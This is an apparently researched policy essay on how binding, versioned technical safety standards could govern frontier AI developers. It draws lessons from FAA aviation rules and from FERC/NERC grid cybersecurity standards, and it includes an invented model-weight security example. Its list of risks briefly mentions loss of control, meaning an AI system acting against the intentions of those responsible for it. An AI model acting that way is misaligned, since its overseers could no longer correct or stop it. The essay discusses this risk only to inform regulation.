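# Binding technical safety requirements for frontier AI developers: issuing them by version and keeping them current

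## What makes a technical requirement binding and versioned

Safety regulators often require companies to follow technical documents that others wrote. For example, an aviation authority can set a performance level for aircraft radios by citing in a rule one dated version of a document that radio engineers have already agreed on. The citation gives that version the force of law. When engineering practice changes, the engineers publish a new version, and the authority decides whether to cite it as well. The result is a technical requirement, meaning a rule that states what a product or its maker must achieve or do, specifically enough for someone to check.

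Members of Congress have proposed binding safety standards for the companies that build the most capable AI models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends following the example of the US aviation regulator. Aviation is a useful comparison mainly because its regulators have decades of practice at updating binding technical rules while keeping it clear what those rules currently require. AI law has barely begun this work.

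### Four layers, from statute to guidance

Aircraft in much of the busier airspace over the United States must broadcast their position using equipment called ADS-B Out (Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast). The equipment typically gets the position from satellite navigation and transmits it, with other data, to ground stations and to nearby aircraft that can receive it. A statute, a rule, a standard and a piece of guidance all concern this equipment, and they differ in who may change them and in whether they are binding.

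The power to regulate comes from the U.S. Code's *General requirements*, section 44701 of title 49, which requires the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to promote safe flight by prescribing minimum standards for such things as the design, construction, cybersecurity and performance of aircraft. The section contains nothing about position broadcasts, radio frequencies or error rates. Much of it derives from a 1958 act, and its generality helps explain why it has lasted. Congress added the word "cybersecurity" in May 2024, but it never had to amend the section to let the FAA regulate ADS-B.

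The FAA uses that power to issue binding rules. The most relevant here is section 91.227 of title 14, *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, which appears in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online copy of its regulations. The accuracy figure for an aircraft's reported position must be below 0.05 nautical miles (about 93 metres), and the figure for its velocity must be below 10 metres per second. The probability that a malfunction sends out false or misleading information may not exceed 10<sup>−5</sup> (one in 100,000) per flight hour. An airborne aircraft must transmit at least once per second. A companion section, 91.225, specifies where aircraft need the equipment.

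Besides those few numbers, a manufacturer needs message formats, power classes and test procedures to build a transmitter. For these, the FAA relies on a standard. A standard is a technical document, often written by an industry or expert body, that binds no one until a law or contract makes it binding. RTCA, an independent organisation whose members come from industry, government, associations and academia, wrote this one, which is called DO-260. The letter after the number marks the edition, meaning one dated or numbered version of the text. DO-260B is dated 2 December 2009, and DO-260C is dated 17 December 2020.

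Section 2 of DO-260C is binding only because the FAA cited it in the rule by title and date, a technique lawyers call incorporation by reference. Material cited this way has the same legal status as text printed in full, as the FAA explained when it added the new edition in *Inclusion of Additional Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out Technical Standard Orders* (2023).

The FAA also issues Technical Standard Orders (TSOs), which set minimum performance for a type of equipment. In the TSO for these transmitters, it directs manufacturers to DO-260. The FAA says it can either accept a TSO as one way of satisfying a rule or write the TSO into the rule itself, as it did for ADS-B Out. To tell whether a document is binding, a reader therefore has to check how the rule uses it, because the title doesn't show this.

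Guidance is the regulator's advice on how to comply. The FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Operations* (2019), an advisory circular for people who fly with the equipment, states that it does not have the "force and effect of law." It describes one acceptable way to meet the regulations but allows others, so an operator can depart from it without breaking the law as long as the aircraft still meets the rule.

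Companies still care about guidance. The FAA received only one comment on its 2023 amendment, from Airbus, which did not object to the binding text. Airbus asked the agency to update two advisory circulars on installing ADS-B equipment because they did not yet reflect the new TSO. The FAA replied that it was revising the circular on ADS-B Out and that companies could keep using the existing one in the meantime.

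That circular, the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Automatic Dependent Surveillance* (2015), uses the term "airworthiness," which recurs throughout aviation law. The eCFR's *Statements about products, parts, appliances and materials*, a rule against false claims in aircraft sales, defines an airworthy aircraft as one that "conforms to its type design and is in a condition for safe operation." The type design is the design that the FAA approved for that model of aircraft. To check the first condition, an inspector must know which document to compare the aircraft against. The second condition concerns the aircraft's actual state, since an aircraft can match its drawings and still have a cracked wing.

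Where an aircraft may fly depends on its equipment as well as its airworthiness. An airworthy aeroplane without ADS-B Out needs permission from air traffic control before it enters airspace where the equipment is compulsory.

### Why the version matters

The path of DO-260C from publication to legal effect took three years and a day.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2009 | Date of DO-260B, and of TSO-C166b, the FAA order that refers to it |
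| 11 August 2010 | Approval of both documents for citation in the ADS-B rule takes effect |
| 1 January 2020 | Aircraft in the covered airspace must carry equipment that complies |
| 17 December 2020 | Date of DO-260C |
| 25 January 2022 | Date of Change 1, in which RTCA corrects errors in DO-260C |
| 10 March 2023 | Date of the edition of TSO-C166c that the rule cites |
| 17 October 2023 | The FAA publishes its amendment to the rule |
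| 18 December 2023 | Equipment may meet either the old edition or the new one |

A company needs to know which of these texts it must meet, because compliance can depend on a single letter in the version's name. Equipment built to versions of the order before TSO-C166b does not comply with the operating rules, according to a note in the FAA's *TSO C166c* (2022). An aircraft owner with a transmitter built to one of those earlier versions cannot rely on it in the airspace where the rule applies, even if it works. A transmitter that meets TSO-C166b still complies, because the FAA kept that version in the rule when it added the newer one. Manufacturers may also keep producing equipment that is already approved, but new models must meet DO-260C.

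The public, by contrast, needs to see what changed and when. In the eCFR, Section 91.225 ends with a history of nine entries, dated from 28 May 2010 to 29 April 2024. Each gives the page in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, where a reader can look up the change. The rule also lists every document it cites by title, edition letter and date. Someone investigating a 2022 accident could use these records to work out exactly which words bound the operator that day.

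Agencies have not always kept their citations current. In a 1979 Federal Register notice, the office that approves these citations complained that many of the cited documents had since changed. Agencies that wanted to apply the revisions were supposed to submit them and announce them publicly, but some had not. Their printed regulations cited old editions while officials enforced later ones, so a company that obeyed the printed text could have been out of compliance. The office considered the problem so widespread that it favoured withdrawing every existing approval and making agencies apply again.

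### A fixed text ages and a moving text escapes control

The obvious way to avoid that confusion is to hold everyone to the edition named in the rule. US federal law does this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), approval to cite a publication covers only the approved edition, not future revisions. This kind of citation, called a static reference, gives companies certainty because the text cannot change until an official changes it publicly. However, the cited edition starts to go out of date as soon as engineers develop newer methods.

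A rule could instead use a dynamic reference, which binds people to whatever edition is current. Under such a rule, DO-260C would have become law in December 2020, errors included, without any action by the FAA. RTCA published the corrections thirteen months later.

Some of the delay was useful, because it gave other people time to find mistakes and the FAA used part of it to take public comments on the new TSOs. A dynamic reference would also have handed a public decision to a private committee that includes the regulated industry. RTCA's engineers may well understand transmitters better than FAA officials do, but Congress gave the power in section 44701 to the head of the FAA, so a court or legislator who dislikes a rule knows who is responsible for it.

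The FAA found a small instance of the same problem in its own drafting. Section 91.227 used to require a "System Design Assurance" value of 2, which on the scale in RTCA's standard meant a probability of at most 10<sup>−5</sup> per flight hour. If RTCA had renumbered the scale in a later edition, the figure in the rule would have become confusing at best. In 2023 the FAA replaced the value with the probability itself, partly so that the requirement would stay the same if RTCA changed the scale.

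The harm from keeping an old edition in force depends on what the newer edition contains. In the ADS-B case the harm was slight. DO-260C added weather reports, distress broadcasts and a wider range of altitudes and speeds, and the FAA considered the old edition good enough to leave in force, so the three-year wait mostly postponed some useful features. The same wait would have been much more harmful if the new edition had removed a cause of aircraft collisions. The ADS-B case therefore supports leaving an old edition in force only where the new edition's changes can be delayed without much harm.

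A delay as long as DO-260C's is probably too long for AI. Amodei describes models that went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If a test for dangerous capabilities took as long as DO-260C to enter a rule, it would have been designed for models from near the start of that period. But rapid progress also makes it riskier for a rule to adopt the latest industry document automatically. Few organisations have the staff and access to write such tests, and AI companies are prominent among them, so the rule could let those companies revise their own obligations. Copying one agency's practice wholesale will therefore not settle the matter.

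### Who the AI rules are for, and which dangers they address

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability. Lawmakers need a test that a company can apply to itself, so they usually identify frontier developers by revenue, spending or training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, compared the main approaches up to June 2026. Its *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that US bills often combine a high compute threshold with thresholds for compute cost or revenue. The European Union sets lower thresholds and can directly cover a smaller model if it poses a systemic risk.

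The risks in view are severe ones:

- **Biological and chemical weapons.** A model could help someone to make or use a weapon that they could not have managed alone. The US bills in the comparison extend this to radiological and nuclear weapons.
- **Cyberattack.** A model could find and exploit weaknesses in software on which banks, hospitals or power grids depend.
- **Loss of control.** An AI system could act against the intentions of the people responsible for it, in ways that they cannot readily stop or correct.
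- **Automated AI research.** AI systems could take over the work of building better AI systems, and so bring on the other dangers faster than people can respond.

Legislators differ on which risks to cover. Every US bill that CSIS examined covers weapons and cyberattacks, and most add loss of control. European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Amodei lists automated research among four areas for mandatory testing, though he has a stake in the outcome because he heads a company that such a law would regulate.

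The current US bills also define catastrophe by its size, with thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds do not specify how improbable such a harm must be before a developer may release a model, whereas the figure of 10<sup>−5</sup> per flight hour sets a maximum probability for false position reports. A frontier model also has nothing like a type design, an approved description against which an inspector could compare it.

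As of December 2026, no US federal statute sets binding technical safety standards for frontier developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would regulate these developers, though one contains no binding federal safety standards. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws.

At the federal level, the companies have so far made only promises. Six of them signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September, which *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) classes as voluntary. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that on 3 December the administration and companies under the accord agreed on deadlines of the end of December for an external auditor and 31 January 2027 for "minimum internal standards"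 for the companies' controls. In the terms of the aviation example, no federal rule cites these standards, so a company could rewrite its own in February without a federal rule being amended first.

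## Deciding what the law fixes and what a standard supplies

A legislature turning the companies' promises into law would have to decide how much technical detail to write into the statute and how much to leave to a regulator's rules or a standard. The statute is usually the slowest of the three to amend, so a technical number written into it is likely to stay in force after it has stopped making sense.

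California nearly enacted such a number. SB 1047, a 2024 bill on frontier AI that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its supporters mostly defended this figure as a rough proxy for the next generation of models. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how the proxy began to fail in the month of the veto, when OpenAI released o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini. Both models improve their answers by using more computing time on each question. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

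Ball and Ramakrishnan would identify developers by something like their annual spending on AI research. They doubt that regular updates would be enough to keep a compute threshold useful, because training compute may be becoming a less reliable guide to what a model can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Newsom requested, recommends that policymakers be able to replace the measure as well as update its value. A statute could allow this by stating the threshold's purpose and letting the regulator change both the measure and the number.

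### Stating a method or a result

At each layer, the drafter can write a prescriptive requirement, which states the method or design a company must use, or a performance-based requirement, which states the result and leaves the method open. A performance-based requirement can still be exact. For example, the limit on false position reports is 10<sup>−5</sup> per flight hour, and the manufacturer decides how to build electronics that achieve it.

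Prescriptive requirements are easier to follow and enforce because the company knows in advance what it must do, and the inspector only has to check whether it did so. But the drafter has to know which method works and revise the text when a better one appears. Companies may also meet the requirements while ignoring their purpose. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites Volkswagen, whose diesel cars behaved differently when their software detected an emissions test. The case also shows a weakness of performance-based requirements, since the emissions limit specified a result and Volkswagen cheated on the fixed test that regulators used to measure it.

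The drafter of a performance-based requirement needs to know only what outcome to demand. Companies can adopt better methods without waiting for a new rule, and have a reason to invent them. But this makes more work for whoever has to judge whether an unfamiliar method achieves the outcome. Regulators reduce that work by recognising a means of compliance, a method they accept as showing that a product meets the requirement. A company that uses a recognised method does not have to argue from scratch that its product complies.

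### How the FAA rewrote its rules for small aeroplanes

The best-documented recent move from prescribing methods to prescribing results is the FAA's rewrite of Part 23 of title 14, which covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a takeoff weight of up to 19,000 pounds (about 8,600 kilograms). The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) explains why the old rules had become outdated. They sorted aeroplanes by weight, number of passengers and type of engine, which worked as long as light aeroplanes were simple. When manufacturers began to build light aeroplanes that were fast and complex, the FAA added stricter requirements, many based on its rules for airliners. Some of these also applied to simple, slow aeroplanes, which became needlessly expensive to certify.

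Weight had been a proxy for complexity, much as training compute is a proxy for capability. Both became less reliable once engineers found another way to achieve high performance.

The old text also had no provisions for some new technologies, such as electric propulsion. A manufacturer with a novel design often needed a special condition (a requirement that the FAA writes for that design), an exemption, or a formal finding that the design was as safe as the rule intended, all of which took time. An advisory committee reported that manufacturers commonly believed the only way to reduce the business risk of certifying a new aeroplane was to avoid novelty. The committee also called the prescriptive requirements a major barrier to fitting safety equipment to existing aircraft.

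Replacing the text took nine years. The FAA began its review in 2008 and set up the committee in 2011. Congress ordered the change in the Small Airplane Revitalization Act of November 2013. The FAA proposed new text in March 2016 and published the final rule on 30 December. It delayed the effective date until 30 August 2017 so that its engineers and the industry's could prepare.

The new text is much shorter. The FAA condensed 32 regulations on the design and placement of instruments and equipment into one, according to *Aviation Certification* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The new regulation requires, in general terms, conspicuous instrument markings that clearly indicate their function. To protect occupants, a manufacturer can propose various seat belts, harnesses or other systems if it can prove that they achieve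 the required result. The FAA also replaced the old categories with four levels based on seating capacity, according to *Part 23 reform FAA releases final rule on small aircraft certification*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

Manufacturers still needed the detail that the FAA had removed. ASTM International, a private standards organisation, set up committee F44 to write it, with members from both manufacturers and regulators. The committee produces consensus standards, which its members develop and vote on together. If the FAA finds a standard acceptable, it announces this in the Federal Register, and manufacturers may use the standard as a means of compliance. They may also propose their own method. In most areas they can keep using the old prescriptive text, except where the FAA introduced new requirements, for example on stalls and icing.

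The FAA accepts a specific dated edition of each standard. Its *Accepted Means of Compliance; Airworthiness Standards* (2022) lists documents such as F3264-21 and F2490-20, in which the last two digits give the year. One column lists any changes the FAA requires before it accepts the text, so the agency can use most of a private standard without endorsing all of it. The notice also limits the accepted methods to traditional aeroplanes and excludes novel designs, so the manufacturers the reform was supposed to help most may still have to propose their own methods and wait for an answer.

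Most commenters supported the proposed rule, but some found it too vague. Air Tractor, a manufacturer, complained that the rules were loosely worded, and the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, a union, thought inexperienced people would struggle to apply them. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, cited a case in which it believed consensus standards had not adequately protected against flutter, a vibration that can break up an aircraft in flight.

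The FAA replied that it would judge every standard itself. It also argued that tighter wording was unnecessary because the new text was meant to provide at least as much safety as the old. The FAA supplied a table showing which old requirements each new one replaced, which engineers could consult if they were unsure how much risk a new requirement allowed.

### What the rewrite has achieved so far

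In 2016 the FAA estimated that the rule would cost $3.9 million and bring $27.8 million in benefits, nearly two-thirds of it from improved safety and the rest from cheaper certification. Savings were not apparent in the first years. The FAA accepted its first set of ASTM standards in May 2018, nine months after the rule took effect, and accepted no more until September 2020, although ASTM published four updates in the meantime. The gap arose partly because the FAA reassigned the person who coordinated these reviews in April 2019.

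Manufacturers and FAA staff told GAO that certifying a design could take longer than under the old rules. One company said it had waited two years for full approval of its own method. No document showed in detail which parts of which standards satisfied which regulation, and staff at one office said that an applicant therefore had to produce ten times as much documentation as before. Some engineers and companies kept checking designs against the old text in case they had overlooked something under the new approach.

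Some of this came from having to learn a new system. The FAA's 2022 notice included a table linking each regulation to the relevant standards, and a guide for reviewers followed that June. GAO has closed all seven of its recommendations, the last after the FAA supplied documents in April 2026. An FAA analysis from March 2025 found that approval times had fallen and that the agency had issued no special conditions or exemptions for aircraft under the new text. The second finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because a regulator mostly needs exemptions when its rules prescribe a design, and the FAA had removed most of those prescriptions.

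Nobody can yet say whether aircraft certified under the new text are safer. The FAA told GAO that very few were in service and that it would probably be quite some time before it could compare them with older ones.

Moving technical detail out of the regulations let ASTM update its standards quickly, but manufacturers could not rely on the updates until the FAA had reviewed them. A legislature that copies this arrangement should budget for reviewers, or the delay will move from amending regulations to reviewing standards.

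### A looser arrangement for airborne software

The FAA gives manufacturers a similar choice over software. During the Part 23 rewrite, the controllers' union asked the agency to define software certification levels in the rule. The FAA declined because it thought they fit better in a means of compliance.

The best-known method is DO-178C, RTCA's standard for developing airborne software. It calls for more evidence when a software failure would be more dangerous. An FAA advisory circular recognises DO-178C as one acceptable way to show that software meets the airworthiness rules, so a manufacturer may propose another. But the FAA expected manufacturers of small aeroplanes to be reluctant to bypass internationally accepted methods unless they had a new process or technology, and the same is probably true for software.

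| Standard | Where the FAA recognises it | May a manufacturer use another method? |
|---|---|---|
| DO-260C (position transmitters) | In the rule itself | No, though the rule also allows the older edition |
| F3264-21 (small aeroplanes) | In a Federal Register notice, under a rule that provides for accepted methods | Yes, if the FAA accepts it |
| DO-178C (airborne software) | In an advisory circular | Yes, if the FAA agrees that it satisfies the airworthiness rules |

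The difference is partly for practical reasons. Transmitters have to send messages in a format that every receiver can read, so a manufacturer cannot be free to invent its own. By contrast, two companies can develop safe software in different ways without causing each other trouble.

### When AI requirements should become specific

The FAA loosened detailed rules after decades of experience with them. Lawmakers who regulate frontier AI have no such rules to loosen, and Schuett and colleagues recommend the opposite approach. Regulators would begin with principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and closely supervise how developers meet them. They would also urgently build up their own expertise, and turn more of the principles into specific rules as good practice emerged.

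The recommendation applies to each requirement separately. To decide how specific a requirement should be, a drafter considers how well people understand the risk, whether they know what would reduce it, how much legal certainty is needed, and how far the companies' interests differ from the public's. To decide who should write the detail, the drafter also considers questions such as who has the relevant expertise and how quickly each body can update its text. Standards bodies are not always faster, since reaching consensus among many participants can be slow.

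Schuett and colleagues apply this approach to nine safety practices from a 2023 UK government paper. They would already make reporting duties quite specific, because governments know roughly what information they need and companies have reasons to withhold it. They would keep requirements for dangerous-capability tests general for now, because the science is young and a developer's own staff often know best how to draw out what their model can do. Security requirements would fall between the two in specificity.

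Schuett and colleagues base this advice on several assumptions, including that safety practices are immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that large companies can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that more detailed rules might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong. Safety practices should mature with time, so a drafter working from a 2024 analysis needs to recheck the first assumption for each practice.

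The most doubtful assumption is that regulators are better at assessing a company's methods than at writing detailed rules. Although reviewers can often spot a flaw in a plan they could not have written, FAA staff with long experience of certifying aircraft still struggled to decide how much detail a manufacturer should provide. A new AI regulator would have less experience and would be reviewing methods that change faster.

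### Whether vague duties let companies judge themselves

A duty to keep risk "acceptable" may leave the company to decide what is acceptable. If nobody checks its decision, the law adds little to a voluntary promise. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles can create accountability gaps, and they expect market pressure to make developers spend too little on safety.

They propose supervision. A developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Independent experts would test models and audit companies, and some of the regulator's staff might work permanently in developers' offices. Bommasani and colleagues call their similar approach "trust but verify", which draws on the industry's expertise but has others verify companies' safety claims.

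Part 23 gives this answer some support. Its wording is broad, but the FAA decides whether a manufacturer's chosen method is acceptable and remains responsible for determining that the design meets the requirements. Who approves the method, and when, therefore matters most. A broad duty can be stricter in practice than a detailed rule that nobody enforces if a competent regulator must approve the method in advance.

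The difficulty is the word "competent." The FAA could tell worried engineers to consult the old requirements, and some of them did. An AI regulator would have no earlier text to fall back on, and Schuett and colleagues assume it would begin with limited expertise. The objection is therefore strongest in the first years of a new regime, when they recommend relying most on principles. Drafters can limit the problem by choosing results an outsider can test and by requiring the regulator's approval before a company relies on its own method.

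### An invented example: protecting model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, for a fraction of what the model cost to train. Weight security is a good example because some of the knowledge needed to write a standard already exists. According to Schuett and colleagues, the details are complex and nobody is sure how serious some AI-specific attacks are, but national security experts know a great deal about defending against capable attackers, including foreign states.

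In this example, a law requires developers to protect model weights from theft, and they can comply by following a standard called WS-1. The law, the standard and all the figures are invented.

| Layer | What it would say | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A frontier developer must protect its model weights from theft, in proportion to the harm that a thief could cause. The regulator must issue rules for this purpose, and may inspect developers and fine those that break the rules. | The legislature |
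| Rule | The protection must withstand an attacker who starts with an ordinary employee's access and has 30 days. The developer must detect unauthorised copying within one hour. It must show that it meets these requirements by following WS-1 Revision A or another method that the regulator has accepted in writing. | The regulator |
| WS-1 Revision A | Encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in tamper-resistant hardware. Require two authorised people to approve any export. Limit outgoing traffic so that a full copy would take at least 60 days to leave the servers. Once a year, have an independent team try to copy the weights under the conditions in the rule. | The standards body, by publishing a new revision |
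| Guidance | A developer that rents servers may use its cloud provider's key hardware if the regulator can inspect the provider's records. Other arrangements may also be acceptable. | The regulator's staff |

The statute contains no technical figures, and the few in the rule all describe results. WS-1 is prescriptive, which suits developers that want to know exactly what to do, and the rule allows those with a better idea to depart from it. The guidance deals with a practical question that the other texts don't answer.

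If researchers discover a flaw in one kind of key hardware, the standards body can exclude that hardware in Revision B without any change to the statute or the 30-day requirement. The regulator would still have to decide whether to accept Revision B, since the rule names Revision A. If attackers became so capable that withstanding them for 30 days offered little protection, the regulator would have to amend the rule, because a new revision of WS-1 would not be enough. The legislature would need to act only if the duty itself were wrong, for example because it covered the theft of weights but not of the training methods behind them.

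A developer might also invent servers that physically cannot send weights out of the building. WS-1's traffic limit would be pointless for that developer, which could ask the regulator to accept its design instead. The regulator would need someone who understands the design well enough to approve or reject it. Until the regulator decided, the developer would have to keep following WS-1.

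## Deciding who drafts the standard and who approves it

In the weight-security example, a standards body wrote WS-1 and the regulator decided whether to accept it. A legislature could instead tell the regulator to write the standard, or let each developer write its own and have someone else check it. Under any of these arrangements, the people who know most about the technology usually work for the companies the standard would bind. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which those companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

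A regulator that writes its own standards does not have to accept the industry's wording, but it needs staff who understand the technology. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that regulatory capture often happens without corruption, because regulators in complex fields struggle not to defer to companies' expertise. Drafting in-house may therefore protect against capture less than it seems to.

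An industry or consensus body can supply the expertise, as RTCA and ASTM do for the FAA, which doesn't have to employ the engineers on their committees. But manufacturers have already negotiated the text with one another by the time the FAA receives it, and the agency may never learn what they decided to leave out.

Frontier developers can also write their own rules. They already publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. A developer knows its own models better than any outsider and can update its framework as soon as it learns something new, but it can weaken the framework just as quickly. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety commitments or worked around them in the past two years. An outside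 check helps only if the checker is independent, which was in doubt when Boeing employees checked parts of the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf.

### How the US power industry drafts its own rules

Electricity companies in the United States vote on the technical rules that bind them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether those rules take effect. Congress created this arrangement in August 2005 by adding section 215 (16 U.S.C. § 824o) to the Federal Power Act. Section 215 allows FERC to certify one organisation to develop and enforce reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. In 2006 FERC certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which is not a government agency.

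Congress tried to limit capture through the conditions for certification. NERC must be independent of the companies that own, operate and use the grid, although they must be fairly represented when its directors are chosen. Its committees must balance different interests, and it must give the public notice of draft standards and a chance to comment. NERC also needs FERC's approval to change its own rules.

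A drafting team writes each new standard, which normally needs 67% approval in a ballot of interested parties, including companies that would have to comply. NERC then files the standard with FERC, which may approve it if it finds the standard just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise but may not defer to NERC on the standard's effect on competition, presumably because established companies could use a technical rule to burden their rivals.

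If FERC disapproves of any part of a standard, it must send the standard back to NERC. It can also order NERC to submit a standard on a particular matter, but section 215 gives FERC no power to write one.

NERC and the regional bodies under it handle most of the enforcement. NERC can penalise a company after giving it notice and a chance for a hearing, and the penalty can take effect from the 31st day after NERC files it with FERC. FERC can uphold, change or cancel the penalty, and can also penalise companies directly. The amount must bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation. Some penalties are small relative to the size of the company. In March 2015, for example, FERC affirmed a $52,000 penalty against NextEra Resources for failing to respond to a reliability coordinator's directive (FERC, *Orders Archives 2015*).

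### Eleven versions of one cybersecurity standard

One of NERC's standards, CIP-003, covers how companies manage the security of the computers that run the grid. CIP stands for Critical Infrastructure Protection, and a further number gives the version. On 18 January 2008, FERC approved the first version and seven related standards, and also ordered changes to them. According to FERC's *Version 4 Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards* (2012), the second and third versions included only some of those changes.

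NERC could move quickly when it had a short deadline and a narrow task. On 30 September 2009 FERC gave it 90 days to make further changes, and NERC's board approved version 3 77 days later. The larger changes took much longer. In April 2012, more than four years after its original order, FERC set a deadline for standards that fully complied with that order. FERC approved version 5 in November 2013 and ordered more changes, as NERC's *Version 5 CIP Standards (Phase III)* records.

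The three latest versions show how long a revision can take, from the finding that prompted it to the day it becomes binding. Most of the dates below come from Wu's *A Review of the New NERC CIP-003 Standards* and FERC's orders.

| Version | What prompted it | NERC files it | FERC approves it | It binds companies from | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-003-9 | NERC's assessment of supply-chain risks, December 2019 | 6 December 2022 | 16 March 2023 | 1 April 2026 | 6 years 4 months |
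| CIP-003-10 | A FERC order of January 2016 and an advisory group's findings | July 2024 | 19 March 2026 | 1 April 2028 | 12 years 2 months |
| CIP-003-11 | A report on coordinated attacks, October 2022 | 20 December 2024 | 19 March 2026 | 1 July 2029 | 6 years 9 months |

Version 10 mainly adapts the standard to virtualisation, in which one physical machine does the work of several. Version 10 will apply for only 15 months before version 11 replaces it. Companies currently have to comply with version 9 while planning for versions 10 and 11.

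Version 11 concerns what NERC calls low-impact systems, which are most of the grid's computers and have fewer security requirements than the rest. An attacker who compromised many of them at once could have a much greater impact. Version 11 requires companies to authenticate remote users, protect their login information in transit and detect malicious traffic. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) estimates that 1,673 organisations will have to comply and that the paperwork alone will cost them about $25 million in total.

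The time from the report to the binding date divides into about 26 months for NERC to produce the standard, 15 for FERC to review it and 39 for companies to prepare. Folkerth (2026), who works for one of the regional enforcement bodies, explains in *CIP low impact from the ground up* that companies need the last period to budget for, buy and install equipment, and that larger ones may struggle to finish in time. An AI developer could probably adopt a new test for dangerous capabilities much faster, since the test might need no new hardware. But an AI regime that copied NERC's process could still spend more than three years on drafting and review.

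The standard also specifies how serious each kind of violation is. NERC's *CIP-003-11* requires companies to review their security policies at least every 15 months. A review up to a month late is a "lower" violation, while one more than three months late is "severe". This makes enforcement more predictable and gives the companies that vote on the standard some influence over how seriously NERC treats a breach.

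### How much control the drafter keeps

NERC and six trade associations asked FERC to approve version 11 without changes. Two members of the public, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, objected that the standard requires companies to detect intruders but does not adequately require them to respond. Haddad wanted FERC to send the standard back, and Ravnitzky wanted FERC to make approval conditional on additions such as response deadlines.

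FERC approved the standard as NERC had written it. It found NERC's focus on access, authentication and detection reasonable, and noted that companies must already have incident response plans. It also dropped its suggestion to study threats to low-impact systems further, which NERC and the trade associations had opposed because NERC was already doing similar work.

This is weak evidence of capture, since FERC's reasons are plausible and Folkerth reads the standard as implying that companies must respond to what they detect. It does show how much influence the drafter has. FERC could have sent version 11 back, but that would have delayed protections that everyone agreed were useful. It could also have approved the standard and ordered changes, as it did in 2008, but it would then have had to wait for NERC to draft them.

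FERC does sometimes catch drafting problems. On the same day, FERC raised concerns in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) about the phrase "per system capability" in the package containing version 10. The phrase creates an exception that a company can apply to itself. Version 11 still uses it in the requirement to authenticate dial-up connections.

### When the industry votes no

The ballot gives companies another way to influence the rules, because they can refuse to pass a standard that FERC has ordered. In June 2024, after winter storms in 2021 and 2022 knocked out large amounts of generation, FERC told NERC to revise its standard on preparing power plants for cold weather. The revised draft failed with 44.54% of the vote, about two percentage points more than in the previous ballot. With FERC's deadline of 27 March 2025 approaching, NERC (2025) announced that its board would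 use section 321 of its rules, which lets it bypass the usual ballot. The board had a new draft prepared, put it out for 45 days of public comment and later voted to send it to FERC.

The board did not use this power until August 2024, when a standard on how solar, wind and similar generators should behave during disturbances had failed several ballots and FERC's November deadline was approaching. FERC (2025) approved the resulting standard in July 2025.

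These cases suggest that the power to order a standard is not enough if the regulated companies can vote it down. NERC's override solved the problem, but it works only if the board is willing to overrule the industry. A legislature could make the process more dependable by letting the regulator write a temporary standard whenever the drafting body misses a deadline.

An industry ballot would be riskier for frontier AI because there are so few companies. If five developers had one vote each and a standard needed 67% to pass, any two could block it. Adding other voters, such as independent researchers and the developers' customers, would reduce that power, but someone would have to decide how many votes they got.

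### Input or authorship for frontier developers

ARI wants the government to write the standards for frontier AI. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* accepts that developers have the deepest expertise and should have real input, but says that "input is different from authorship". Developers would still write their own safety frameworks, including how they test for each risk and why those tests are sufficient. A federal regulator would set the minimum that every framework must meet, drawing on developers' published commitments, government analysis and independent research. The regulator could set that minimum above common industry practice, and if one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, it could later require that safeguard of everyone.

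ARI would eventually let accredited private verifiers help examine whether a developer follows its own framework, but only the government would judge whether that framework meets the federal standards. At the start, government examiners would do all the work. If enough competent verifiers emerged, each developer would also choose a verifier for each type of risk. Later, two verifiers could examine each type of risk, one chosen by the developer and one by the government, but the government would always carry out some examinations itself.

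Ball would give private bodies a much larger role. A government commission would license several of them, and each would publish its own technical standards, certify the developers that met them and audit those developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary for developers. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

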